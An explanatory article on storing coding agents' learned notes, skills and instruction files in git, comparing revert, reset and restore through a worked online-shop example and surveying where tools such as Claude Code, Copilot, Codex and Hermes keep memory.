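# Git history as an audit and rollback layer for coding agents that learn across tasks

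## What coding agents keep between tasks and how git restores files

A coding agent is a large language model combined with software, called the harness, that lets it read a code repository, edit files and run commands. The harness provides the model's tools, controls what text it sees and runs the loop in which it acts, reads the result and acts again. When given a bug report, the agent searches the project for the relevant files, changes some of them, runs the tests and uses the error messages to try again.

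Many coding agents keep nothing between tasks. Others keep things such as a note that the test database needs a certain setting, a written procedure for publishing a release, or a useful script. Learned state is everything an agent keeps from earlier tasks that can change how it acts in later ones, and a lesson is one item of it. Much of this is ordinary text, so it can be stored in git, the version-control system that most software projects already use to record changes to their code. It seems a team could then manage what its agent has learned the way it manages code, by reviewing an addition before accepting it, tracing a bad one to its source later, and removing it. Whether this works depends on what the agent keeps, where it keeps it, and what git does when someone undoes a change.

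### Assets, architecture and parameters

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, an August survey of 108 methods, write the reusable part of an agent as a triple:

A = (S, H, θ)

S stands for the agent's assets, H for its architecture and θ for the parameters of its model.

Assets are the resources the agent can draw on, which the survey sorts into memory, skills, tools and context. A memory item consists of a piece of knowledge, the evidence for it and the conditions under which it applies. For example, an agent might write the note "the import test fails unless the cache server is running". The evidence is the session in which the agent found this out, and the note applies to this repository for as long as the project uses that server, though the note itself may not mention either. Some coding agents also have automatic memory, which consists of notes they write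 without being asked, often in a folder outside the repository. A skill is a reusable procedure that the agent can load, written as instructions (often in a file called SKILL.md), code or both. Tools are programs the agent can call, and some agents write their own while they work. Context includes the instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness loads as standing guidance for a project.

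Architecture covers the harness, the order of the working steps and how cooperating agents divide the work. The same lesson, such as checking file paths before deleting anything, can be written down as a skill or built into the architecture. A skill works only if the agent retrieves it and decides to follow it, whereas a check built into the harness runs on every delete command, even if the check is mistaken.

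Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Storing a lesson by changing them affects many decisions at once and leaves no file in which a person could read the lesson.

Of the 108 methods, Zhou and colleagues count 51 that mainly change assets, 43 that change architecture and 14 that change the model. Model changes are rarer still among commercial products. As of September 2026, their catalogue held no product that publicly documents lasting changes to model parameters learned from a user's repository. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of reversing such changes. A person can delete a bad note, and can also remove a bad harness edit because it is code, though by then the edit may have affected every task run through the harness. Restoring an earlier copy of the model's parameters removes every change made since, both good and bad.

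The triple also distinguishes a change to the project's code from a change to the agent. Each task run produces a software artifact (typically a patch to the project), a record of what the agent did and some feedback, such as test results. The patch belongs to the project. The agent itself changes only if something in the record or the feedback leads to a new S, H or θ, and a later task uses it. A proposed lesson may first have to pass an admission check, meaning any test, review or approval required before later tasks can use it. In the survey's notation, a proposed agent Ã replaces A if the check accepts it; otherwise A stays as it was.

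A coding agent can write a good patch and still record a bad lesson from it. An agent that gets a failing test to pass by restarting the database may write down "restart the database whenever a test fails". The passing test is evidence for the patch but provides almost no support for that rule. Zhou and colleagues reserve the name "self-evolving" for agents whose retained changes demonstrably improve later work. That definition is too narrow for a discussion of rollback, because the lessons that most need removing are the ones that made things worse.

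Git does not make this distinction. It treats the repaired function and the new line in AGENTS.md as changes to text files, and one commit can contain both.

### What git records

A repository is a folder whose files git tracks. Willison's *Using Git with coding agents* describes a commit as a timestamped bundle of changes to those files, with a message describing the changes and an author's name. Each commit points to the one before it, so the commits form a history. A diff is the line-by-line difference between two versions. A branch is a separate line of commits where someone can try a change before merging it into the main line. A clone is a copy of the repository, including its history, on another machine.

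A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another. It is a feature of hosting services such as GitHub, not git itself. Reviewers can see the diff and comment on it, and automatic tests usually run. When a lesson is stored in a tracked file, the pull request is the obvious place to check whether to admit it.

The blame command shows the last commit that changed each line of a file, with its author and date. In an instruction file, this identifies the commit that introduced a suspicious rule, unless somebody has since reformatted the line. When nobody knows which change caused a problem, the bisect command runs a binary search through the history for the earliest commit at which a given test fails. Someone must first turn a complaint such as "the agent has become careless about payments" into a condition that a script can check.

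One limit is that git leaves ignored files out of its commits. Projects list the names or patterns of these files in a file called .gitignore, typically to exclude passwords, personal settings and temporary output. If a tool writes the agent's notes to an ignored file, or to a folder outside the repository, git has no history of them to inspect and no earlier version to restore.

People can also rewrite the history itself. They can drop commits, combine several into one or change the messages, and Willison says coding agents are very good at this. He advises against treating git history as a permanent record of what happened and calls it "a deliberately authored story" about the project. His advice is sensible for someone who wants a readable history but awkward for an auditor. A team that wants evidence of what its agent learned, and when, has to forbid rewriting on the branch that holds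 the evidence, which hosting services let it do. Even then, the author's name on a commit proves little, because git takes it from settings on the local machine, and an agent working on a developer's laptop may commit under the developer's name.

### Revert, reset and restore

Git offers several ways of going back, and they do different things to the history.

A revert computes the opposite of an earlier commit's changes, applies it to the current files and records the result as a new commit, leaving the faulty commit in the history. The folder must hold no uncommitted changes when the command runs, according to Git's manual page. The reverted commit need not be the latest. Hamano's *git revert*, an older version of that page, gives the example of reverting the fourth-last commit on a branch while the three after it stay in place. An option applies the reversal to the files without committing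 it, so that a person can review it or keep part of the original change.

A reset moves the branch back to an earlier commit and drops the later commits from its history. A soft reset leaves the files as they are, while a hard reset overwrites the tracked files with the earlier version and discards any uncommitted changes to them. The dropped commits stay listed for a while in a local log called the reflog, and during that time they can be recovered.

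When given a source commit, `git restore` replaces the chosen files with their versions from that commit. It doesn't change other files or the commit history, and the restored versions become part of that history only when someone commits them.

### Three commits and a wrong rule

Suppose a small online shop keeps its instruction file, AGENTS.md, in its repository. Commit 1 creates the file with two sections. The "Testing" section has the rule "Run the full test suite before every commit", and the "Style" section has the rule "Store all times in UTC".

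In commit 2 the agent adds the line "Skip the payment tests; they fail at random" under "Testing". The rule is wrong. The tests had failed because the test server was down that afternoon.

In commit 3 the agent rewrites the refund code and adds a sound rule, "Store amounts of money as whole cents", under "Style". It does not run the payment tests because it is following the rule from commit 2.

A week later a developer notices the wrong rule and wants it gone.

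| Action | Rules now in AGENTS.md | Refund code | Commits on the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full suite; skip payment tests; UTC; cents | New | 1, 2, 3 |
| Revert commit 2 | Full suite; UTC; cents | New | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Restore AGENTS.md from commit 1 | Full suite; UTC | New | 1, 2, 3, and a new one once somebody commits the file |
| Hard reset to commit 1 | Full suite; UTC | Old | 1 |

The revert is the best fit because it removes the one bad line, keeps the good rule about cents and leaves a record of both the mistake and the correction. Restoring the whole file loses the good rule, and the hard reset also loses the refund work.

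The revert went smoothly because the example is simple. If commit 3 had edited the wrong rule itself, say to "Skip the payment and invoice tests", the reversal would no longer have matched the text in the file, and git would have stopped with a conflict for someone to resolve by hand. If commit 2 had also contained a bug fix, the revert would have removed the fix along with the rule, so a lesson needs its own commit to be easy to withdraw. Mixed commits like this may well be common, since many teams squash all the commits of a pull request into one when they merge it.

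The revert does not remove the refund code from commit 3, and nobody has run the payment tests on that code. Other clones and branches keep the wrong rule until they incorporate commit 4. A session that loaded the file before the revert still has the old text in its context. Any later lesson the agent derived from the rule also remains, as does the note "payment tests are flaky" if the agent saved it to its automatic memory. Restoring files also does not undo what the agent has already done to outside systems, such as issuing a payment or sending a message.

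### Audit, file restoration and behavioural rollback

The example runs together questions that need separate answers.

In the example, an auditor who wants to see what the agent learned can find the rule's exact wording, date and commit in git, but not the reason for the rule. Commit 2 doesn't mention that the server was down, unless the agent happened to write that in the message. Guo (2026), in *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle*, makes this complaint about code in general. Git records every line a team ships, but the alternatives the agent weighed and the corrections a developer typed are in session transcripts that disappear. The auditor lacks provenance, the record of which session, evidence and author produced a lesson. Git can store this record, but someone has to write it.

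Git can restore tracked files byte for byte. It is harder to restore the other data the agent reads. For instance, a memory system may search its notes through an index, which can still contain a note whose file is gone. Zhou and colleagues therefore require a rollback to restore associated indexes, dependency bindings and derived settings as well as the visible text.

Does the old behaviour return? This is behavioural rollback: the agent acts again as it did before it adopted the lesson. The survey has a measure that can make the idea exact, although its authors introduce it for a different purpose, to express how much an update changes an agent. At a given point in a task, x, the agent has some probability of taking each possible next action. The difference between two versions of the agent is

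δ(x) = d(π_new(· | x), π_old(· | x))

where π is the list of those probabilities and d is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. It is 0 if the versions act alike at x and 1 if they never choose the same action.

The numbers in this shop example are invented. Before commit 2, when the agent was about to commit a change to payment code, it ran the payment tests 90 per cent of the time. With the wrong rule in place, it ran them 20 per cent of the time, a distance of 0.7. If it runs them 90 per cent of the time again after the revert, its earlier behaviour has returned, at least at this decision point. If it runs them 60 per cent of the time, a distance of 0.3 remains, even if the file was restored exactly. Because the agent's choices vary from run to run, a single good run after a revert shows very little, and estimating δ takes many runs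 from matched starting points.

The measure also covers lessons that never mattered. A retrieved note may repeat what the agent could already see, or a skill may recommend what the agent would have done anyway. In either case δ was already 0, and removing the lesson changes only a file. So even a clean history of lessons doesn't show which ones influenced the agent.

A text file leaves no trace in a model whose parameters stay fixed, so with the same harness and exactly the same input, the model assigns the same probabilities to its next action. If the old behaviour does not return after the files are restored, something else the agent runs on or reads must differ from before. This could be a second copy of the note, a later rule, the code itself, or a new version of the harness or model, so the hard part of behavioural rollback is finding everything that has to be restored.

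Anyone undoing a change to an agent's memory must also choose which state to restore. *ChronoMem* (2026), which describes a version-control system for agent memory, takes an undo request in ordinary language, picks an earlier version and restores a snapshot of the whole memory. The agent must then behave as if only the restored memory were available, even if it has seen later events. This target is clear, but restoring it also removes everything the agent learned after the snapshot, including the shop's rule about cents. A git revert is meant to remove the bad lesson and keep everything else. The result is a state that never existed, and it may differ from the one the agent would have reached without the bad lesson. Without commit 2, the agent would have run the payment tests before commit 3, and commit 3 might have been different.

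### Two views of lessons in files

According to Zhou and colleagues, research and products favour memories, skills, tools and editable harnesses because people can limit such changes to one user or repository, inspect them before use and reverse them. They imagine an agent that treats these components as a versioned system, in which independent checks govern what it adopts and later tasks show what to keep or roll back. Guo goes further and argues that the memory belongs inside the repository's own version control. He has a stake in this argument because he builds a tool based on it, but the approach is attractive because teams already have the review habits and the history, and nobody has to invent a new kind of database.

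Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Always-On Agents* that coding agents work on code that already has version control, "yet the memory layer does not use it". One of their examples is MemRepair, a program-repair system that stores past fixes and learns from failed checks, but does not restore its memory to a known good state when a stored fix later proves wrong. Of the 435 works they collected on agents with lasting state, 269 deal with retrieving that state and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offer any rollback mechanism. The collection also covers robots, web agents and medical assistants, and they call it a scoped map rather than a census, so 27 in 435 is not an estimate of the share of coding agents that can roll back their memory.

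The two views are compatible, since one concerns what files make possible and the other concerns what memory systems do with that possibility. Zhou and colleagues concede that end-to-end guarantees of reversibility are not yet standard. A stronger challenge to the hopeful view is Ding and colleagues' finding that none of those 27 works reports how often recovery succeeds, how much state it loses or what resources it takes.

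## Where current tools store what the agent learned

Most commercial coding agents keep instruction files in the repository, but the notes an agent writes for itself usually go to a folder in the user's home directory or to the vendor's own service. Reverting a commit in the project does not change notes stored in either location.

Coding agents typically store their own memory separately from the instructions people write for them. According to Anthropic, each Claude Code session begins with an empty context, into which the harness loads the project's CLAUDE.md and the agent's automatic memory. People write CLAUDE.md and share it through version control, while Claude writes the memory, which stays on one machine. The same division exists in OpenAI's agent Codex and in Windsurf, a code editor that its owner Cognition now documents as Devin Desktop. OpenAI's *Memories* recommends AGENTS.md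 or checked-in documentation for rules that must always apply, and Cognition's *Memories & Rules* recommends version-controlled rules for knowledge the agent has to reuse reliably.

Three other products handle their notes differently. GitHub centrally stores the facts its Copilot agents learn and shares them with everyone who uses this feature on a repository. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has an experimental feature that holds its drafts until a person accepts them, according to Google's *Auto Memory*. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, writes notes and skills without approval unless the user turns on an approval step, according to the company's *Persistent Memory*.

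Each date or version in the table's first column refers to the documentation used for that row. The tilde (~) stands for the user's home directory.

| What the tool keeps | Where | Does git track it by default? | Does a person approve it first? | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and rule files for all these tools, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and `.devin/rules/` | Repository | Yes, once someone commits them | Only if the team reviews changes to them | Git revert or restore |
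| Claude Code: automatic memory (version 2.1.309) | `~/.claude/projects/<project>/memory/` | No | No | Edit or delete the files |
| Copilot Memory: facts and preferences (June 2026) | GitHub's service | No | No; Copilot rechecks facts before use | Owners delete facts, users delete preferences; unused entries expire after 28 days |
| Gemini CLI: accepted notes (August 2026) | Private project memory directory, or `~/.gemini/GEMINI.md` | Not for the home-directory file; unstated for the other | Yes | Edit the files |
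| Gemini CLI: accepted skills (August 2026) | `~/.gemini/skills/`, or `.gemini/skills/` in the workspace | Only the workspace copy, once someone commits it | Yes | Delete the skill, or revert the workspace copy |
| Codex: memories (May 2026) | `~/.codex/memories/` | Not in the project's history | No approval step described; feature off by default | Switch memories off; OpenAI discourages relying on hand edits |
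| Windsurf: automatic memories (July 2026) | `~/.codeium/windsurf/memories/` | No | No | Edit the memory in a settings panel |
| Hermes Agent: notes (undated) | `~/.hermes/memories/` | No | Optional, off by default | Edit or delete; no archive of deleted notes |
| Hermes Agent: skills (undated) | `~/.hermes/skills/` | No | Optional, off by default | Delete; Hermes archives the skill and can restore it |

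A toolmaker's documentation is good evidence of where the tool is meant to write and which commands its users have. It can't show how often agents save wrong notes, whether a deletion removes every copy, or whether the agent behaves differently afterwards. An announcement that a feature has been removed also doesn't establish whether its data still reaches the model. Cursor, another code editor with a built-in agent, removed its Memories feature in version 2.1.17, according to a reply in *Memories not showing*, a thread on its support forum. A reply in *Are my memories gone?* (2025) describes the removal as intentional. Users could export their memories to a file and move them into Cursor's rules. But in *Can't clear memories*, a user of the later version 2.2.44 reported that the agent still listed 32 memories, with no way to delete them. This is one unconfirmed report, and a model can be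 wrong about what is in its context.

Retention rules also change. In March 2026, GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) described memories as expiring automatically after 28 days. By June, GitHub was describing a limit that applied only to unused memories, with a timer that may restart whenever Copilot successfully validates and uses one. A wrong fact that would have been gone within a month could therefore last indefinitely if Copilot keeps using it.

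### Claude Code's editable notes

Claude Code's automatic memory is a folder of plain Markdown files, so a user can read, edit or delete any note. The folder contains an index called MEMORY.md and one topic file per memory. At the start of each conversation, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. Claude opens a topic file only when it needs the detail.

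Anthropic lists four kinds of note: information about the user, corrections and confirmed approaches, ongoing work and decisions, and places to look outside the project, such as an issue tracker. Claude is supposed to leave out anything already in CLAUDE.md and anything it can derive from the code, including debugging fixes. The feature is on by default in local sessions, and Claude decides what to save.

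A developer can also store a rule outside the repository by accident. If a developer asks Claude to remember "always use pnpm, not npm", Claude saves the rule to automatic memory. The developer has to name CLAUDE.md in the request to get the rule into the project's tracked instructions.

Such a note has almost no provenance beyond its type and the time it was last written. The session transcript would help, but Claude Code deletes transcripts after a set period (about 30 days by default) and keeps memory files, so the note may eventually be all that is left of the session.

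Untracked files can determine which tracked instructions apply. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it. A private CLAUDE.local.md, which Anthropic advises users to keep out of git, counts as a CLAUDE.md. A developer who creates this file for personal preferences therefore stops Claude Code from reading the team's AGENTS.md on that machine, without changing the repository's history. Claude Code can log which instruction files load, when and why, through a hook, which is a command that runs automatically at a fixed point. A team needs both this log and the git history to know which instructions its agent was following.

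### What checkpoints capture and miss

Several agents save checkpoints so that a user can undo recent work without using git. According to Anthropic's *Checkpointing*, Claude Code saves one before every prompt that starts a turn. The `/rewind` command goes back to a chosen prompt and restores the code, the conversation or both. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for a session's 100 most recent checkpoints and deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint, unless the user sets a longer period.

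The checkpoints track files that Claude has changed with its own editing tools. If a shell command changes a file that Claude has not otherwise edited, rewinding does not restore it. Most edits by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts, also stay in place unless the main conversation had already edited the same file. Anthropic refers users to git in both cases. Checkpoints also normally miss changes that a person makes in another editor or that a concurrent session makes.

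None of this is designed to remove a lesson the agent has learned. The rewind menu has options for code and conversation but none for memory, so a user would have to test whether rewinding to a point before Claude saved a note also removes the note. Even if it does, the checkpoint belongs to one session and lasts about a month, while the note stays until someone deletes it.

According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, Hermes Agent stores its checkpoints as git commits in a separate repository under `~/.hermes/checkpoints/`, which leaves the project's own history untouched. The feature is off by default. When it is on, Hermes takes at most one snapshot per folder per turn, before it writes a file or runs a destructive command such as `rm`. It keeps up to 20 snapshots per project and deletes the snapshots of projects it has not touched for seven days.

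Hermes records a fingerprint of each file it writes, and a rollback skips any file that no longer matches its fingerprint, on the assumption that the user has edited it since. The rollback also drops the latest turn of the conversation so that the agent's context matches the restored files. It does not cover the agent's notes, which are stored outside the project folder, and saving a note does not trigger a snapshot.

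### A note that survives a revert

In this version of the online shop example from the previous section, the wrong rule about payment tests goes into Claude Code's automatic memory instead of AGENTS.md.

1. The test server is down and the payment tests fail. The developer assumes that they fail at random and asks Claude to remember to skip them. Claude writes a topic file, `feedback_testing.md`, and adds the line "Payment tests are flaky; skip them" to MEMORY.md. Both files are in the home directory.
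2. Acting on the note, Claude takes the payment tests out of the shop's test script and commits the change. The commit contains the new script and no trace of the note.
3. A customer receives the same refund twice. The team finds that nobody has been running the payment tests and reverts the commit. The script includes them again, and git shows a clean working folder.
4. The developer starts a new session. Claude Code loads MEMORY.md as usual, with the line about flaky tests still in it, and Claude may skip the tests or take them out of the script a second time.

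This example is hypothetical, but it could happen without a software bug, because storing and loading notes this way is documented behaviour. Only the agent's last step is uncertain, since Claude treats its notes as context and may not follow them. If CLAUDE.md asks for the full test suite, the note contradicts it, and Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions.

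Stronger git commands would not have helped the team. A hard reset changes only the repository. A new worktree (a second working folder attached to the same repository) uses the same memory folder. Blame and bisect can't trace the note because no commit ever contained it. A colleague who checks out the same commit on another machine probably won't see the problem.

The repair is quick once the developer thinks to look in the memory folder. The developer opens it with `/memory`, deletes both the topic file and its line in the index, and starts a new session. Deleting only the topic file would leave the index line, which loads in every session.

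Deleting a note may not be enough in other tools. Hermes Agent keeps all past conversations in a searchable database, so the agent can still find an old claim after the note containing it is deleted. OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), a developer document in the Codex source code, describes how Codex builds its notes in two stages. Codex first extracts a memory from each past session and saves it in a database. Later it copies a selection of these extracts into the memory folder, where an internal agent merges them into the finished notes. If a user deletes a line from a finished note, the extract behind it stays in the database, and a later merge could presumably write the line again. That may be why OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits.

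Researchers have shown that tampering with such outside stores can persist across projects. Hermes Agent scans new notes for known patterns of injected instructions and stolen credentials before accepting them, but this scan isn't designed to catch an honest mistake about a test server.

### Approving notes before use

Google's Auto Memory has a person review each draft before the agent uses it. When Gemini CLI starts, a background agent looks through transcripts of earlier sessions. It considers only sessions that have at least ten user messages and have been idle for at least three hours, and by default it proposes nothing unless the evidence is strong.

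A proposed change to a note becomes a patch file, and a recurring procedure becomes a draft `SKILL.md`. Both go to an inbox, where the user reviews each item and accepts or discards it. No session loads them automatically from the inbox. The user also chooses whether to save a new skill in the workspace's `.gemini/skills/` folder, where it can become part of the repository, or in the home directory, where it stays personal and outside git.

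This is a real admission check, but a limited one. Google explains that the agent can still follow an explicit instruction to remember something by editing the memory file directly. The shop's wrong note began with such a request, so it would have bypassed the inbox. When a note does go through the inbox, the reviewer may already believe it, so approval may not catch an error. The inbox also belongs to one user. Auto Memory cannot edit the project's shared GEMINI.md, so someone still has to write any lesson for the whole team into a tracked file.

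Auto Memory's future is also uncertain. It is off by default, and Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that Gemini CLI would stop serving consumer accounts on 18 June in favour of a new tool, Antigravity CLI. Companies with enterprise licences and users with paid API keys kept their access. Lyalin and Mullen list skills and hooks among the features that carry over, but do not mention Auto Memory.

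Hermes Agent's optional approval step covers more because it applies to everything the agent tries to save, including what it proposes in a background review after a turn. Each approval applies only to what the user saw, so if a note changes while a proposed edit to it is waiting, Hermes refuses the edit even when the user approves it. But the step is off by default, so the agent normally saves without approval, and the user finds out later or not at all.

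### Rechecking facts at the time of use

Copilot checks facts later, when an agent is about to use them. In the design GitHub (2026) described in January, an agent that discovers something useful for future tasks calls a tool to save it, with citations to the specific lines of code that support it. When a later agent encounters the fact, it reads the cited code on the current branch and uses the fact only if the code still supports it. In GitHub's own tests, the few extra reads added no significant delay.

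Copilot checks a fact's citations against the current code, so it can use the fact on one branch and ignore it on another where it is false. GitHub also lets Copilot learn from pull requests that were closed without merging, and relies on the same check to keep Copilot from using those facts unless the current code supports them.

Copilot's design is also the only one in the table in which a revert can disable a lesson without anyone editing the store. Suppose Copilot had saved the fact "the test script leaves out the payment tests", with a citation to the script. The revert changes the cited lines, so the citation check should fail and Copilot should ignore the fact. The fact stays in the store until someone deletes it or it expires, and it would pass the check again if someone reapplied the change.

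The check is much less effective against the original mistake. The claim "The payment tests fail at random" would cite the payment tests, which the revert does not change. Nothing in the repository shows that a server was down that afternoon. An agent rereading the tests might doubt the claim, but it could just as easily find them consistent with it. In March GitHub claimed that, thanks to validation, "stale or inaccurate context is never used". That is too strong, because rereading the code works well for catching outdated facts but poorly for catching conclusions that were wrong from the start.

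Copilot checks personal preferences less strictly. Their citations may include the user's own words, and Copilot uses its "best judgment" to decide whether a preference still applies. Users can delete their preferences, and repository owners can delete facts. GitHub does not describe a way to return the store to an earlier state.

### Putting the memory folder under git

If a tool stores memory in local folders without a version history, users can add one with git. Letta, a platform for agents with memory, has git built in, but Claude Code needs some manual setup. In *Putting Claude Code Under Version Control*, Rahn reports tracking configuration files this way since July 2025 and memory since April 2026. Rahn moved the memory folder into a private git repository, left a symbolic link (a pointer in the file system) at the old location, and committed the files. Claude still reads and writes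 at the same path, and git can track every change. Anthropic also provides a setting, `autoMemoryDirectory`, that points Claude Code to a different folder and should make the link unnecessary.

When Claude turns a correction into too broad a rule, Rahn restores the file's earlier version from git. In the shop, the developer would find the commit that added the note about flaky tests and revert it. If that commit had added both the topic file and the index line, the revert would remove both.

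The shop would now need to revert a commit in each of two repositories, with nothing connecting the two commits unless someone writes the project's commit hash in the memory commit's message. The link also doesn't commit changes, so if Claude writes a note on Monday and rewrites it on Tuesday, and the user commits on Wednesday, the first version is lost. A script that commits after every session would reduce these losses.

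Rahn likes that Claude can look up its own earlier setup through git, and finds this useful for debugging. This access is a drawback for rollback, because a withdrawn note stays in the history and an agent that searches there can read it again. Rahn's account shows that one person found the arrangement workable, but it doesn't compare Claude's behavior before and after a note was removed.

Keeping an agent's notes in Git can also expose secrets, because a committed password stays in the history even after someone deletes the line. Removing it from the history means rewriting the record that the user wanted for auditing. One of the example entries that Nous Research offers to Hermes users gives a staging server's address and port and the location of its access key. Codex removes secrets from its notes automatically, but OpenAI still tells users to review the files before sharing them. Rahn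 keeps the repository private, which limits who can see a committed secret but does not keep secrets out of commits.

Codex keeps a small git repository in its memory folder to work out what has changed since the last successful merge. After each merge, it deletes the file that lists the changes, so that removed content does not stay in git's storage, and then resets the baseline for the next comparison. This protects privacy but discards the history, so a user who wants an audit trail has to copy the notes elsewhere.

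The arrangement also covers only one machine. Anthropic does not share memory files between machines. Rahn suggests a private remote repository with a pull before each session, but works on a single machine and has not tried it. If agents on two machines both wrote notes, they would produce ordinary merge conflicts in files that no person wrote.

The most important problem for a team is that nobody has to review a note before Claude uses it. Claude still reads the live folder, so a new note can affect the next session before anyone has committed it or looked at the diff. Each colleague also has a separate store with its own mistakes. Sharing one repository of notes would expose personal preferences, and new notes would still enter it without review.

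A lesson that matters to the whole team therefore belongs in the instruction file, where it can go through a pull request. Cognition likewise advises Windsurf users to have the agent write such lessons to a rule or to AGENTS.md. Whoever moves a lesson there should also delete the original note. Otherwise, if the team later reverts the rule in AGENTS.md, the original note will still load from someone's home directory.

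## What repository histories record about skills and instruction files

Git keeps every committed version of a lesson saved in a tracked file. Several research groups have studied these histories in public GitHub projects. Their studies cover both rules that people wrote and lessons that agents drew from their own work, because the same files contain both. The studies still give a fair idea of the records an auditor would have.

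### What projects commit

*Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) searched 32,564 established open-source projects, by file name and path, for files that configure coding agents. As of February 2026, 2,853 projects had such files. Of these, 2,586 had instruction files but only 158 had skills. Most of the 601 skills were plain text, and 514 had no scripts, reference documents or other resources. A follow-up, *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026), drew on a larger pool and collected configuration files from 4,738 repositories.

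Claude Code's subagents can keep their own memory folder between sessions, but Galster and colleagues found no project that had committed one. Developers may not use the feature, or they may keep its files out of git. The finding fits the toolmakers' documentation, in which the notes an agent writes for itself are mostly stored outside the project's history.

### How the files change

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined every commit to 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories. Of the files written for Claude Code, 67 per cent had changed in more than one commit, compared with about 60 per cent for Copilot and Codex. The edits were usually one to three days apart. A typical commit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for each of the three tools.

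The researchers also read 100 commits made after the files first appeared. Sixty-six added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones and no more than 19 removed any. Single-line removals came a median of 16.6 hours after the previous commit to any instruction file in the repository, compared with 36.7 hours for all commits in the sample. The researchers interpret these removals as tidying up, but they could also be quick withdrawals of rules that had just gone wrong. The interval doesn't show how long the removed line had been in force. The study's labels also don't separate reverts from other deletions, so they can't show how often teams roll a lesson back.

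Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, did similar work on skills, starting from a public snapshot of 138,133 SKILL.md files without their history. They sampled 1,500 of its repositories, took up to 40 skills from each, and rebuilt each file's history with a git command that follows renames. Of the 7,959 sampled skills, 3,159 (40 per cent) had at least two versions, in 856 repositories. This share is a lower bound because the researchers counted a skill as unrevised if they could not clone its repository within their time limit. The same limit kept large projects out of the main sample, in which no repository has more than 375 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity).

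In 2,608 of the revised skills, the last version differed from the first. The other 551 ended with their original text, for example because a commit only moved the file or someone later undid an edit.

The researchers compared the first and last version in each of the 2,608 pairs. In 55 per cent, maintainers had added or deleted a rule or a step in a procedure. The researchers' experiments show that such edits can change what an agent does. In another 19 per cent, maintainers had changed examples or code but no rule, and in 14 per cent they had changed only prose. The true share of rule changes may well be higher, because the program that sorted the lines recognised fewer than one in five of the absolute rules ("must", "never") and the conditional ones in a hand check. The percentages describe skills rather than single commits, since a pair typically spans two revision commits.

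Wang and colleagues then compared the 6,957 commits that revised a skill with other commits in the same repositories. Harness configuration here means CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md, settings, hooks and similar files.

| | Commits that revise a skill | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed (median) | 7 | 2 |
| Also change harness configuration | 29% | 10% |
| The same, matched for repository and commit size | 23.0% | 18.5% |
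| Carry an AI agent's or bot's signature | 37.6% | 40.5% |

Large commits change more files of every kind, which accounts for much of the gap between 29 and 10 per cent. In the matched comparison, the difference is 4.5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 7.3), most of it from CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and the configuration of other agents. This association doesn't show that one edit led to the other.

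The unmatched figures are the relevant ones for planning a revert, because a revert applies to the whole commit. The median commit changes seven files, so reverting it will usually undo more than the skill. Restoring only SKILL.md avoids this, but 29 per cent of these commits also changed harness configuration, and a companion rule in CLAUDE.md would stay in force after the skill had gone back to its old text.

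### What a diff leaves out

One skill in the study, note-organizer, contains instructions for filing notes. Its first version, from January 2026, directed the agent to the rule files in `.cursor/rules/`. The fourth version, from March, requires the agent to read an index of projects at `knowledge/projects/_index.md`. A reader can't tell from the diff whether the agent had been misfiling notes, the owner had switched tools, or someone had reorganised the folders.

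The commit message is the natural place to record the reason for a change. Wang and colleagues looked for changes prompted by a new model and rarely found them. Only 0.4 per cent of commit subjects, the first lines of the messages, name a model version. An annotator read a sample of 120 commits and found that 4.2 per cent targeted a model or a platform, while 28 per cent added content, 20 per cent followed a change in code or tools, and 18 per cent corrected an error. Even the error-correction label doesn't identify the session in which the error was found, or the evidence that the new rule would fix it.

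These figures count only reasons that somebody wrote down. The researchers point out that maintainers may well revise a skill because a new model behaves differently and never mention it. A team that replaces its model and wants to remove the workarounds it wrote for the old one would find almost none of them by searching the log for the old model's name.

### Who wrote the rule

The signatures in the table come from a bot account listed as the commit's author, a footer that the tool adds to the commit message, or a trailer. A trailer is a labelled line at the end of the message, such as `Co-authored-by:` followed by a name.

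All three can miss an agent's work, because some tools leave no traces and developers can delete the traces that others leave. Galster and colleagues found commits with such signatures in 72.1 per cent of their 2,853 projects and call this a lower bound for that reason. The traces can also overstate an agent's contribution. A signature applies to the whole commit, so a rule the developer dictated looks the same as one the agent generated itself.

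Authorship doesn't show whether a rule came out of the agent's earlier work, which is what matters most for learned state. An agent may write down a preference its developer has long held, and a developer may write down something the agent discovered. The two percentages in the table are close, which suggests that agents take part in revising skills about as often as in other work in these repositories, but the percentages don't measure how many of the skills are lessons the agents learned.

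According to GitHub's *Manage and track agents*, commits from Copilot's cloud agent name Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author, and are cryptographically signed, which GitHub marks as "Verified". This is better evidence of authorship than a name taken from someone's local Git settings, but it covers only one product and doesn't show who wrote which parts of a commit.

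### Linking a commit to its session

If the reason for a rule is in the session transcript, a commit can at least point to that transcript. *Agent-Written Code Needs More Than Git*, by the developer Julien Danjou, describes a small Claude Code hook that adds the session's ID to each commit as a trailer. The ID takes up almost no space and reveals nothing about the conversation. But the hook doesn't save the transcript, so once Claude Code has deleted it, the ID is useless unless someone has kept a copy.

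GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced a similar trailer in March. Every commit from Copilot's cloud agent now includes a link to the full session logs, which GitHub describes as permanent. The repository stores only the link, so clones stay small, but an auditor depends on GitHub for the logs.

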